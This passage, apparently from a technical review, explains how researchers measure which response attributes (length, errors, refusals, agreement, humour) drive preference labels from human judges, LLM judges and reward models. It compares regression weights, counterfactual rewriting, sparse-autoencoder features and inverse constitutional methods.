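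$$\kappa = \frac{p - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 2p - 1, \qquad \text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

If a trait separates 40% of pairs and agrees with the label in 70% of those, kappa is 0.4 and strength is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Strength is also the share of all pairs in which the chosen response shows more of the trait (28%) minus the share in which the rejected response does (12%), a difference of 16 percentage points.

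Because strength includes relevance, a trait that separates only 5% of pairs can't have a strength above 0.05, even if the judge always prefers it. On Arena data, Findeis and colleagues report a strength of 0.16 for "more verbose" and −0.05 for acknowledging limitations or uncertainty. The first is about three times as large because verbosity separated 96% of pairs, while acknowledging limitations separated only 27%. Dividing each strength by its share of pairs implies that the more verbose response won about 58% of the time, and the response that acknowledged more limitations won about 41%. When responses differ on these traits, the two effects are therefore similar in size but opposite in direction.

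Movva and colleagues report the win-rate change instead. They drop the pairs in which neither response shows more of the attribute, and fit

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(c + \beta D + \gamma \ell)$$

where $D$ is 1 if A shows more of the attribute and 0 if B does, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $c$ is a constant. The win-rate change is the average, over all the remaining pairs, of

$$\sigma(c + \beta + \gamma \ell) - \sigma(c + \gamma \ell)$$

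The win-rate change is how much A's predicted chance of winning rises when the attribute favors A instead of B and the difference in length stays the same. Because it measures the full change from disadvantage to advantage, an attribute that wins 60% of its pairs has a win-rate change of 20 percentage points, from 40% to 60%. Its degree of preference is 60%, so the two measures are not directly comparable.

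If length plays no role, the win-rate change equals kappa, so multiplying it by the share of relevant pairs gives the strength. In Arena data, Movva and colleagues find a win-rate change of −31 points for refusals, which distinguish the responses in 16% of pairs. The product is −0.05, the same strength that Findeis and colleagues report for refusing to answer. The match may be partly luck, since the two teams filtered the Arena data differently and only one controlled for length.

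The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. The table uses invented counts from 400 pairs and assumes that neither attribute is related to length or to any other attribute.

| | Humour | Formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the responses differ | 20 | 160 |
| Wins for the response with more of it | 16 (80%) | 96 (60%) |
| Attribute weight without a prior | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| Attribute weight with a Laplace prior of scale 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
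| Strength | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Win-rate change | +60 points | +20 points |

Humour ranks first by win-rate change and by the weight without a prior, while formatting ranks first by strength and by the weight with a prior. All four numbers correctly describe the same choices. The win-rate change is best for estimating how a joke affects a response's chances, ideally with its margin of error, because 20 pairs leave a lot of uncertainty. Strength is more useful for finding out what shaped most of the labels in a dataset.

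The measures also control for different things. Li and colleagues' weights control for 28 other attributes, the win-rate change controls only for length, and strength controls for nothing. Findeis and colleagues report strengths of 0.16 for verbosity, 0.11 for factual correctness and 0.10 for confidence on Arena, but their scorer often selects the same response for all three attributes. The same choices therefore contribute to each strength, so we can't add the strengths together.

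### How weights go wrong

Leaving out an attribute can make a regression show a preference that the judge doesn't have. Suppose a judge ignores length and picks the more accurate response 80% of the time, and the longer response is the more accurate one in 70% of pairs. The longer response then wins 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). A regression with length as its only attribute gives length a weight of 0.49, so the judge appears to prefer longer responses.

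Adding accuracy to the list solves the problem only if the scorer can detect it reliably. With perfect scores for accuracy, the weight for length falls to zero. But if the scorer identifies the more accurate response only 80% of the time, length keeps a weight of 0.37, and the weight for accuracy is 0.69 instead of its true value of 1.39. The regression attributes part of the effect of accuracy to length because length still helps predict which response was accurate. In practice, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored factual correctness much less reliably than verbosity. We should expect regressions to understate the weights of attributes that are hard to score and overstate the weights of easily scored attributes that correlate with them.

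An omitted attribute, such as relevance, can also depend on the prompt. Movva and colleagues found that responses mentioning environmental sustainability did badly in one dataset, apparently because the topic was irrelevant to what users had asked.

Even with a complete list of attributes and a good scorer, closely related attributes are hard to separate. If the longer response is almost always the more detailed one, the data can show that length and detail have a combined weight of about 0.4, but not how to divide it between them. The prior doesn't help much because its penalty depends on the total size of the weights, so the penalty is the same for 0.4 and 0 as for 0.2 and 0.2. Only pairs in which the shorter response is more detailed can show how to divide the weight, and there may be very few of them.

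Interactions between attributes are hard to add to the formula. A researcher could include a term for each combination of two attributes, but 29 attributes would require 406 extra weights, more than the number of pairs for most kinds of request.

Li and colleagues fitted each kind of request separately because preferences varied a lot between them. If judges reward jokes in creative writing and penalise them in medical advice, a single weight for both could be near zero. But smaller groups contain fewer informative pairs, so the prior has more influence on the results. Most groups in the sample have 400 pairs regardless of how often users make that kind of request, so an average across groups describes a balanced mixture of requests rather than typical Arena traffic.

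### Making responses more or less assertive

All of these problems arise because researchers don't control how the responses differ. A weight estimated from such responses can still help predict which response will win and what a reward model will learn. But to find out whether an attribute influences the judge, researchers need to change that attribute and see whether the choice changes.

Hosking and colleagues did something similar with human judges. They gave language models hidden instructions to write in a particular style, such as "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", or to use simple or complex language. The models produced 1,500 outputs, made up of news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Separate groups of crowdworkers then rated each output's overall quality, marked its errors, and rated how assertive and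 complex it was, for a total of 7,200 annotations.

The crowdworkers' quality ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. Hosking and colleagues leave the causal direction open, since assertive outputs might really be better, or people might perceive good outputs as assertive.

The style instructions also affected refusals, which rose from 3.5% of outputs with no style instruction to 24% with the cautious one. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter, and outputs in simple language seemed less assertive. A low rating for a cautious output could therefore reflect its tone, its brevity, or its refusal to answer. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals from their main analysis of errors, which rules out the last explanation there.

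Their result on factual errors is more convincing because it compares two assessments of the same text. The researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error and used their own answers as an estimate of the truth, although they acknowledge that these aren't strictly unbiased. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and more in assertive outputs than in cautious ones. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

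This makes the human weight of 0.53 for avoiding severe errors harder to interpret. A judge who doesn't notice the wrong date in response A can't penalise it, and A's confident tone makes them less likely to notice. The regression weight combines how often people detect errors with how much they mind the ones they detect. The study by Hosking and colleagues suggests that the weight is low at least partly because people miss errors, though they may also tolerate some that they notice.

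The study also shows that human attribute scores can be biased. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes paired an output with the wrong prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked these outputs as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though they were told to judge factuality regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people's overall impression of an output influences their other answers. If so, part of the weight that a regression assigns to human-scored accuracy will come from people rating the responses they like as more accurate.

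### Rewriting one attribute at a time

A more direct approach is to rewrite an existing response so that only one attribute changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) applies this to reward models, using GPT-4o for the rewrites. The instructions are simple, for example to make a response longer "but change *nothing* else".

GPT-4o does not always change only the attribute it is asked to change. In one case, the original response apologised for not understanding the term "task rabbit" and asked the user to clarify. Reber and colleagues asked for a version with positive sentiment, and GPT-4o produced a cheerful explanation of what Task Rabbit is. The reward rose from 0.077 to 0.108, but we can't attribute the whole increase to sentiment because the rewrite also replaced a request for clarification with an answer.

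To solve this, they ask GPT-4o to make the cheerful version negative again, and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. The second rewrite still explained Task Rabbit and received a reward of 0.094. The estimated effect of sentiment is therefore 0.108 − 0.094 = 0.014, less than half the 0.031 estimated from a single rewrite. Both rewrites answer the question, so that difference from the original no longer affects the estimate.

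In general, let $y$ be a response that has the attribute, $y^-$ a rewrite that removes it, and $y^{-+}$ a rewrite of $y^-$ that restores it. For a reward model $R$, the two estimates are

$$\text{single rewrite: } R(y) - R(y^-), \qquad \text{double rewrite: } R(y^{-+}) - R(y^-)$$

Averaging the double-rewrite differences gives the correct causal effect under two assumptions. The first is that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o is just as likely to fix a typo when adding the attribute as when removing it. The second is that the reward is additive, so fixing a typo adds the same amount to the reward whether or not the response has the attribute.

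Reber and colleagues tested the method on a case where they had good reason to expect a particular answer. They took film reviews and added typos only to those that began with a vowel. Typos should lower a reward model's score, but the first letter should have no effect. One review with added typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly suggests that it has no effect. Across the whole dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the estimates from single rewrites and from comparing average scores moved further from zero.

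Another test replaced the reward model with a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative. It used about 9,000 reviews, selected so that the share of long reviews rose in steps from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and fell correspondingly among negative ones. As the shares diverged, the simple comparison of averages gave a growing estimated effect of length on positive ratings, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

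When Reber and colleagues tested leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did. They conclude that the well-known bias of reward models towards long responses may be mainly an artefact of how people have measured it. This casts serious doubt on any weight for length that comes from correlations alone, though they tested reward models, and human judges could behave differently.

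It also depends on what "longer" means. When GPT-4o lengthened a list of the advantages of solid-state drives, it added explanations to the items, so the rewrite changed the amount of information as well as the word count. Other attributes don't apply to every response. When asked to give negative sentiment to a neutral question about folding clothes, GPT-4o described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues checked for such cases by reading the rewrites, and acknowledge that no objective standard exists for a good rewrite.

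They also estimate the effect of removing an attribute from responses that have it separately from the effect of adding it to responses that lack it. These effects can differ substantially, but using a regression weight means assuming they are equal.

Later work still uses rewriting but tries to improve the rewrites. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models using rewrites in which a language model degrades a single quality of an answer and changes as little else as possible. It treats these rewrites as approximations, since a perfect counterfactual text is unattainable.

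*RewardExplainer* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to grade the quality of such rewrites from 1 to 10. Ordinary rewrites averaged 9.38 for adding an attribute but only 7.97 for removing one. A more careful procedure, called evidence-guided rewriting, raised the removal score to 9.32. Grades from GPT-4.1-mini showed the same pattern. Because models assigned these grades, they are only a rough guide to quality. But if removing an attribute is harder than adding one, the unintended changes may also differ by direction, in which case double rewriting would not cancel them completely.

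These methods suit reward models because a reward model can score a new text almost instantly, whereas human judges would have to label every rewritten pair. Some attributes would still be easy to test with human judges. In the example pair, we could correct the dates and the length of the war in response A, change nothing else, and see how many more judges choose it. Length would be harder to test, because making B four paragraphs long would mean adding either facts or padding, and judges might like one and dislike the other.

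## Finding attributes without a list

Researchers have to think of an attribute before they can weigh or rewrite it, and some influences on the labels are too specific for anyone to guess. In Community Alignment, for example, responses that emphasise sustainability have a win-rate change of −34 points. Neither the 29 attributes of Li and colleagues nor the 40 traits in Feedback Forensics cover the environment, so a researcher using either list would miss the effect.

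Several teams therefore derive the attributes from the data. Some look for recurring differences between paired responses and use the preference labels only at the end. Others show a model which response was preferred and ask it to suggest why.

### Learning features from the differences

Movva and colleagues first convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. They then subtract response B's numbers from response A's. The result contains information about how the responses differ, but people can't interpret it directly.

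To make it readable, they train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The network describes each difference using 32 features, but it has to set most of them to zero and rebuild the 1,536 numbers from the rest. This limit pushes it towards features that each capture one difference found in many pairs. In outline,

$$e(A) - e(B) \;\approx\; \sum_{j=1}^{32} z_j\, d_j$$

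where $e$ is the embedding, $d_j$ is a fixed pattern of 1,536 numbers for feature $j$, and $z_j$ is the feature's activation, which shows how strongly it applies to this pair. On average, only four activations per pair are not zero. A positive activation means that A shows more of the feature, and a negative one means that B does. For the two answers about the Hundred Years' War, the activations might be 0.9 for a detailed narrative, 0.4 for a definite tone and −0.7 for admitting ignorance (the features and numbers are invented).

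The choice of 32 features leaves out real differences. With 128 features, the number of distinct features on Community Alignment rose from 24 to 72. But a smaller share of the 128 were distinct and easy to describe, and using them did not improve predictions of the labels.

To name each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is especially strong and describes what sets the responses apart. It does this five times, with different pairs each time. GPT-5-mini then tests each description on 300 other pairs by deciding which response fits it better, if either does. Movva and colleagues correlate these decisions with the feature's activations and keep the description with the highest correlation. They discard the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features remain.

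This test is lenient because, with 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of roughly 0.18 is enough to pass. The average was 0.33, though even a perfect description would score below 1, since GPT-5-mini can give only three answers while the activations vary continuously. A feature called "uses emojis" may still respond to other things too. Movva and colleagues advise treating the names as starting points and reading pairs with a range of activations.

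The researchers use the preference labels only in the last step, when they estimate each feature's win-rate change with length held constant. A team could therefore run the earlier steps before paying annotators, to check that its responses differ in the ways it wants to study.

### How well the features explain the choices

Movva and colleagues first tested how well the features predict the labels, using AUC, the chance that a predictor scores a random pair that A won higher than a random pair that B won. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For comparison, they fine-tuned a reward model on the full text. The last column below shows the features' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's improvement.

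| Dataset | Autoencoder features | Full embedding difference | Fine-tuned reward model | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

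Results on individual datasets vary widely around the average. On Arena, a handful of readable features predict votes almost as well as the reward model does, but on HH-RLHF they miss most of the information the reward model captures, much of which is already missing from the embeddings. One reason may be that the embeddings cover only the responses, while whether a reply is harmful often depends on the request. Adding combinations of prompt and response raised the embeddings' AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674.

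The method is also poorly suited to studying accuracy. Embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct, so Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions. They would probably have removed the Hundred Years' War pair too. If they had kept it, the features could have captured A's length and B's admission of ignorance, but probably not the difference between 1437 and 1453.

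A second test used Community Alignment, where some annotators explained their choices in writing. The autoencoder's input did not include these explanations. In 5,000 pairs, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive ones.

This result is encouraging, but the test was an easy one. Responses hardly differ on an inactive feature, so an annotator had little reason to mention it. The test also ignored direction, so praise for discussing AI counted as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI". The result therefore shows that the features capture differences people notice, but not that the estimated effects are right.

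Three machine-learning researchers from outside the team reviewed the 47 features that best predicted the labels in five datasets. They found all 47 understandable and 41 helpful.

The features also seem fairly stable. When Movva and colleagues repeated the process on HH-RLHF with a different random starting point or embedding model, they found similar features. But some of the matches are loose. One run produced a feature described as withholding instructions for a harmful or rude act, and its closest match in the other run was described as giving brief answers without specific detail. A safety researcher would draw different conclusions from those two descriptions.

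### Asking a model why a response won

In constitutional AI, a model judges responses according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the process. They start with the labels and look for a short constitution that would lead a model to make the same choices. The procedure has five steps:

1. A model reads a pair, sees which response won, and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
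2. An algorithm groups similar principles, using their embeddings.
3. It picks one principle at random from each group.
4. A model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and votes for A, for B or for "not relevant".
5. The researchers discard principles that don't help to reproduce the labels or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. They rank the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keep the top few.

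The ranking in step 5 is equivalent to ranking by strength, so it also favours common attributes. The 10% threshold removes rare attributes. Humour and harmful information both fell below that threshold in the Arena pairs scored with Feedback Forensics. At those rates, the default settings would discard a principle about either one, even a principle that predicted every choice correctly. Researchers can lower the threshold, but they then have to judge principles on very few pairs.

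To test a constitution, Findeis and colleagues give it to a model and measure how often the model's choices match the labels. This test can be misleading when the labels reflect ordinary tastes, because the model may match them just as often without using the constitution. On AlpacaEval's human labels, GPT-4o did about as well with a constitution as without one.

The researchers therefore reversed every label and derived a new constitution from 65 of the reversed pairs. On 65 other pairs, GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels without the constitution and 66% with it, so the constitution must have contained information about the labels. When they repeated the test with 324 pairs for deriving the constitution and 324 for testing it, the figures were 34% and 61%. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with constitutions written by GPT-4o, so a low score can also mean that the model is bad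 at following instructions that conflict with its usual choices.

Even an accurate constitution does not show why people chose as they did. In one experiment by Findeis and colleagues, the principle of selecting the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57.1% of the Arena votes to which it applied. Few voters probably wanted a response to be *overly* long. "Select the more detailed response" might fit nearly the same votes and would describe a much more reasonable preference. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions can explain the same data equally well and that none of them shows what caused the choices.

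The proposals also depend on which facts the model can recall. If a judge chose response B in the Hundred Years' War pair, a model that can recall the dates could propose "select the more accurate response", while one that can't might propose "select the shorter response" and would never test accuracy on that pair.

In *VibeCheck*, a related system, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o small batches of paired responses from two models and asked how they differed, such as formal versus friendly. Two other models scored the pairs on each proposed difference. The researchers then looked for pairs where these scores failed to identify which model had written which response, and asked for further differences.

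Dunlap and colleagues compared VibeCheck's results with a study in which 200 people had described how ChatGPT's answers differ from human ones. VibeCheck found most of the same differences but missed that ChatGPT may make up facts and that it sticks to the literal question. They suspect that GPT-4o overlooked these because they are weaknesses of GPT models.

On Arena data, the differences that VibeCheck found between models identified which model wrote a response 80% of the time but predicted users' choices only 61% of the time. Dunlap and colleagues report that these differences did better than a list of ten common ones that GPT-4o wrote in advance. The lower figure for users' choices makes sense because VibeCheck searches for differences between the models, and users may not care about all of them.

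### Splitting a reward model into components

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) also work with differences between embeddings, but without an autoencoder or written principles. A reward model usually turns a response into a list of numbers, $\phi(x,y)$, and combines them into one score using weights $w$. Luo and colleagues look for many sets of weights, so each response gets many scores. They call the result Decomposed Reward Models.

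They take about 550,000 labelled pairs, including data from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and subtract the rejected response's numbers from the chosen one's:

$$z_i = \phi(x_i, y_{w,i}) - \phi(x_i, y_{l,i})$$

They then apply principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that varies most, and so on. These directions are the solutions $w_k$ of

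$$\Sigma\, w_k = \lambda_k w_k, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i z_i^{\top}\big]$$

Each direction becomes a scoring rule, $w_k^{\top}\phi(x,y)$. Luo and colleagues get 2,048 of these rules from the smaller of their two reward models and mostly use the first 100.

The method starts with labelled pairs but makes little use of the labels. Reversing a label changes $z_i$ to $-z_i$, which leaves $z_i z_i^{\top}$ the same. The derivation also assumes that the differences average to zero, but their average is the typical change from a rejected response to a chosen one, so removing it discards the most direct evidence of what judges preferred. The components therefore describe how responses differ (measurable preferences) much more than which differences judges prefer (expressed preferences).

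Luo and colleagues argue that the components are nevertheless linked to preference learning. They approximate the Bradley-Terry objective, with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, and get $c\,\Sigma w = 2\lambda w$, which principal components appear to solve. They leave the constant $c$ unspecified, but it works out to $-1/4$. Since $\Sigma$ has no negative eigenvalues, the only solution is then $w = 0$. They describe the link as approximate, but this argument does not establish even an approximate link, so the case for the method has to come from its results.

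Those results are strong for some attributes. Luo and colleagues used test sets in which the better response was, for instance, the funnier or the more scientifically rigorous one. On humour, the best of 100 components from the smaller reward model scored the better response higher 96.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for a single score trained in the usual way. They picked the best component using the same test pairs, which inflates its accuracy, but the best of 100 rules that guessed at random would rarely exceed 70% on a set of this size.

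They also combined the components, using a few labelled examples to set the weight of each. For the smaller reward model, the table shows the accuracy of the combined scores and of 100 random directions combined in the same way.

| Test set | Single trained score | Random directions | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 69.0% | 90.7% | 97.5% |
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 71.3% | 78.9% |
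| Safety | 75.9% | 80.0% | 78.3% |

Random directions produced most of the improvement on humour and did slightly better than the components on safety. Much of the benefit must therefore come from the reward model's internal numbers and the new labels. The components improve results further for some attributes, but not all.

The components are also hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues linked them to attributes by checking which component scored best on each test set, without examining each component individually, so the names still depend on a list. The component that did best on humour also tied for best on user-friendliness. A high score on it could mean that a response is funny, is approachable, or has some other quality that the two test sets share.

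Movva and colleagues found a similar problem when they replaced their autoencoder with principal component analysis. GPT-5 could reliably name only 4.9 of 32 components on average, compared with 19.6 of the autoencoder's features. They used general text embeddings rather than a reward model's internal numbers, so this is not a direct test of Decomposed Reward Models. A plausible general reason is that if longer responses also tend to be more detailed and better formatted, the direction of greatest variation will mix all three. An autoencoder can represent them separately because its features don't have to be at right angles.

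### Comparing the autoencoder with written principles

Movva and colleagues report that their method finds more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI. They took the ten leading features from each method on five datasets and counted how many predicted the labels with the other features and length held constant, first for each method separately and then with all 20 features together.

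| Dataset | Autoencoder, separately | Principles, separately | Autoencoder, together | Principles, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Community Alignment | 9 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| HH-RLHF | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Reddit | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Total | 43 of 50 | 28 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 21 of 50 |

The totals support the claim, but the advantage does not appear in every test. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the methods tied when tested separately, and the written principles did better when tested together.

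The count also favours the autoencoder because its features are measured by their activations, which contain more information than the three-way votes used for the principles. A significant result for a feature therefore applies to its activation, which the feature's name may describe only loosely, whereas a principle is tested in the same words that the reader sees.

The methods also find different attributes. The principles tended to be general, such as answering the question directly and specifically. They did not include the Arena voters' dislike of refusals or the Community Alignment annotators' dislike of sustainability advice, both of which the autoencoder found. Movva and colleagues conclude that the two methods can complement each other.

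Discovery methods miss some attributes because of the settings used. Movva and colleagues note that none of the ten leading principles on Arena captured a preference for formatting. But when Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles from a mixture of Arena and PRISM data, one was a preference for numbered lists, and it matched 62.3% of the Arena votes it applied to. The fixed list in Feedback Forensics also covers formatting and refusals. Discovery is most useful for attributes like sustainability, which nobody had thought to put on a list.

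### Why fixed lists are still useful

An attribute discovered in one dataset may have no counterpart in another, which makes the datasets hard to compare. In the Feedback Forensics paper, Findeis and colleagues ran Inverse Constitutional AI and VibeCheck on 1,000 MultiPref pairs, once with expert labels and once with non-expert labels. Neither method produced any attribute with the same wording for both groups. For example, Inverse Constitutional AI returned "provides more detailed explanations" for the experts and "provides a more detailed analysis" for the non-experts. These probably mean much the same thing, but we can't tell from the names whether one group cared more about detail.

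The fixed list makes it simple to compare experts with non-experts. Verbosity had a strength of 0.23 in the experts' labels and 0.35 in the non-experts'. The responses and their trait scores were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the labels. Reusing the scores also saves money, whereas the discovery methods needed a full new run for each group.

Different tools can give different results even when they score the same traits. When Findeis and colleagues used VibeCheck to score ten traits from their own list on the expert data, the two tools' results had the same direction for eight. The exceptions were verbosity and conciseness, which had almost no effect in VibeCheck's results. Length should be one of the easiest attributes to score, so this mismatch is a reason not to compare numbers from different tools.

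In the same experiment, the discovery methods suggested level of detail, completeness and technical complexity, none of which is among the 40 traits on the fixed list.

Researchers can combine the approaches by discovering attributes first and then scoring all the data on the same list. Movva and colleagues did this to compare datasets. They selected features that apply widely and had GPT-5-mini score 10,000 pairs from each dataset on every feature.

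Researchers should estimate the weights on pairs they did not use to discover the attributes. If they test 400 useless principles at the usual 5% significance level, about 20 will seem to work by chance. The risk is greater when a model proposes principles after seeing which response won, because it can nearly always generate a plausible reason.

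## Human and AI judges compared on the same responses

Replacing human judges with a model saves money, but the model may reward different qualities. Li and colleagues tested this on 5,240 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena. They took 820 pairs from knowledge questions, 820 from requests that fit no category, 400 from each of eight other kinds of request, and 400 from queries that OpenAI's moderation tool or the dataset's toxicity tags had marked as unsafe.

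The human labels are votes by the Arena users who wrote the prompts. The model labels come from GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and 30 open models with 6 to 72 billion parameters. All the judges chose between the same responses, and every regression used the same attribute scores, so differences in the weights reflect differences in the judges' choices.

### Sensitivity to errors

The table gives the average preference for avoiding each kind of error, where 50% means the error made no difference to the choice.

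| Errors avoided | Humans | GPT-4-Turbo | Top figure among the other 31 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 62.86% | 76.19% | 65.27% |
| Moderate | 52.45% | 58.00% | 55.67% |
| Minor | 49.01% | 50.11% | 50.54% |

Humans barely penalised moderate errors. The prior is probably not the main reason, because moderate errors were about as common as severe ones (0.61 and 0.59 per response on average), so the prior should shrink both weights by similar amounts. Minor errors were rarer, at 0.23 per response, so the evidence that judges ignore them is weaker.

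Li and colleagues conclude that humans are less sensitive to errors than advanced models such as GPT-4-Turbo. The table supports this for GPT-4-Turbo, but none of the other 31 models exceeded the human figure for severe errors by more than 2.4 percentage points. GPT-4-Turbo may simply have been better at recognising errors, and it had an advantage in this comparison because it had also scored the errors.

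The human figure is also an average over many voters, so we can't tell from it whether most people mind severe errors a little or some people mind them a lot. If half the voters reacted to severe errors exactly as GPT-4-Turbo did and the other half ignored errors completely, the response without the error would win (76.19% + 50%) / 2 = 63.1% of the time in pairs that differed only in a severe error. This is almost exactly the human result.

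### Harmlessness, humour and admitted limits

For each kind of request, Li and colleagues list the three attributes, out of 29, with the highest degrees of preference and the three with the lowest. Neither "harmless" nor "admits limits" reached the top three for humans or GPT-4-Turbo. The table shows where either attribute fell into the bottom three. "Middle" means ranks 4 to 26.

| Kind of request | Harmless: humans | Harmless: GPT-4-Turbo | Admits limits: humans | Admits limits: GPT-4-Turbo |
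|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | bottom 3 | bottom 3 | bottom 3 | middle |
| Chitchat and value judgements | middle | middle | bottom 3 | middle |
| Code | middle | middle | bottom 3 | middle |
| Creative writing | bottom 3 | middle | bottom 3 | bottom 3 |
| Daily tasks | bottom 3 | bottom 3 | bottom 3 | middle |
| Exam questions | middle | bottom 3 | middle | middle |
| Functional writing | middle | bottom 3 | middle | middle |
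| Knowledge questions | bottom 3 | bottom 3 | bottom 3 | middle |
| Language tasks, such as translation | middle | middle | bottom 3 | middle |
| Other | middle | middle | bottom 3 | bottom 3 |
| Unsafe queries | bottom 3 | middle | bottom 3 | middle |

"Funny" ranked in the middle for both judges in all eleven groups, including creative writing. It appears only once in the published lists, in GPT-4-Turbo's bottom three for queries that contain a mistake or bias. Few responses contained any humour, so its weight probably stayed close to zero regardless of how much the judges valued humour.

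An attribute can rank low without being disliked. "No minor errors" was in the humans' bottom three for five kinds of request, but its average degree of preference was 49%, close to indifference. The low rank of "harmless" in advice and daily tasks probably does not reflect dislike either, since nearly all the responses there were harmless. GPT-4-Turbo placed "harmless" in the bottom three as often as humans did, five times out of eleven. The claim that GPT-4-Turbo gives more weight to harmlessness than humans do therefore depends on particular groups, especially the unsafe queries.

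In that group, the humans' three least-preferred attributes were politeness, harmlessness and admitting limits. A typical refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that," has all three. Li and colleagues infer that users want answers even to unsafe queries. But these voters had written the unsafe queries themselves, and other people might judge the refusals differently. GPT-4-Turbo's three most-preferred attributes for the same pairs were avoiding severe errors, correcting the user's mistakes and sounding authoritative.

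The human dislike of admitted limits is much broader. It was strongest for unsafe queries and for chitchat and value judgements, but admitting limits was in the bottom three for nine of the eleven groups. The question about the Hundred Years' War would count as a knowledge question. For that group, the humans' top three attributes were avoiding severe errors, being long and being relevant, so voters would have two reasons to choose the long answer with the wrong date and one strong reason to reject it. GPT-4-Turbo's top three were avoiding severe errors, being clear and avoiding moderate errors.

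### Agreeing with the user

For the 388 queries that expressed a subjective stance, humans' strongest preference was for responses that supported the stance, an attribute that was not in GPT-4-Turbo's top three. When a query contained a mistake or bias, GPT-4-Turbo's strongest preference was for responses that corrected it, while the humans' top three attributes were relevance, avoiding severe errors and rich information.

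The human voters were reading responses to their own opinions, whereas GPT-4-Turbo was reading responses to someone else's, so this result may not show that people reward flattery and models don't. A fairer comparison would include people who had not written the prompts.

MultiPref comes close to this because its annotators judged responses to prompts from earlier datasets. In Findeis and colleagues' analysis, when two responses differed in how much they agreed with the user, MultiPref's human annotators chose the one that agreed more 52% of the time, compared with about 65% for Arena voters. The prompts and responses also differ between the datasets, so this doesn't prove that it matters whether people are judging agreement with their own opinion. But it suggests that replacing users with paid annotators might remove some of the preference for agreement, even without an AI judge.

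For creative writing and daily tasks, humans and GPT-4-Turbo most favored the same three attributes: novelty, avoiding severe errors and satisfying the user's constraints.

### How much the models resemble one another

Li and colleagues compared two judges by correlating their 29 weights for each kind of request and averaging the correlations. A correlation of 1 means the weights rise and fall together perfectly, even if one judge's weights are much larger.

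Models of similar size had similar weights. The average similarity was 0.83 among the smaller models (up to 14 billion parameters) and 0.88 among the larger ones (over 30 billion), but only 0.74 between the two groups. The developer mattered much less. Among the open models, the average similarity was 0.81 both within and between series such as LLaMA-2 and Qwen.

Smaller models choose less consistently, which makes their weights noisier and lowers any correlation. But if both groups had the same underlying preferences and differed only in noise, their similarity should be between 0.83 and 0.88. It was 0.74, which suggests that their preferences differ too. Humans and GPT-4-Turbo both differed considerably from most of the open models and were closest to the largest, Qwen-72B and its chat version.

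The researchers also compared ten base models, which had only learned to predict text, with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions or human preferences. For nine of the ten, the average similarity between the base model and its fine-tuned versions was between 0.84 and 0.96. The exception was LLaMA-2-7B, at 0.52. Its choices were so inconsistent that the regression could hardly predict them, so the low figure may reflect noise more than the effects of fine-tuning.

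Fine-tuning made the models choose more firmly. The average gap between the log-probabilities of "A" and "B" was 1.01 for the base model Mistral-8x7B, or odds of about 2.7 to 1, and 7.61 for its fine-tuned version, or odds of about 2,000 to 1. The regression doesn't capture this change because it uses only which response the model chose. These models date from 2023, and the result may not apply to newer ones with much more training after the base stage.

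### Experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo on MultiPref

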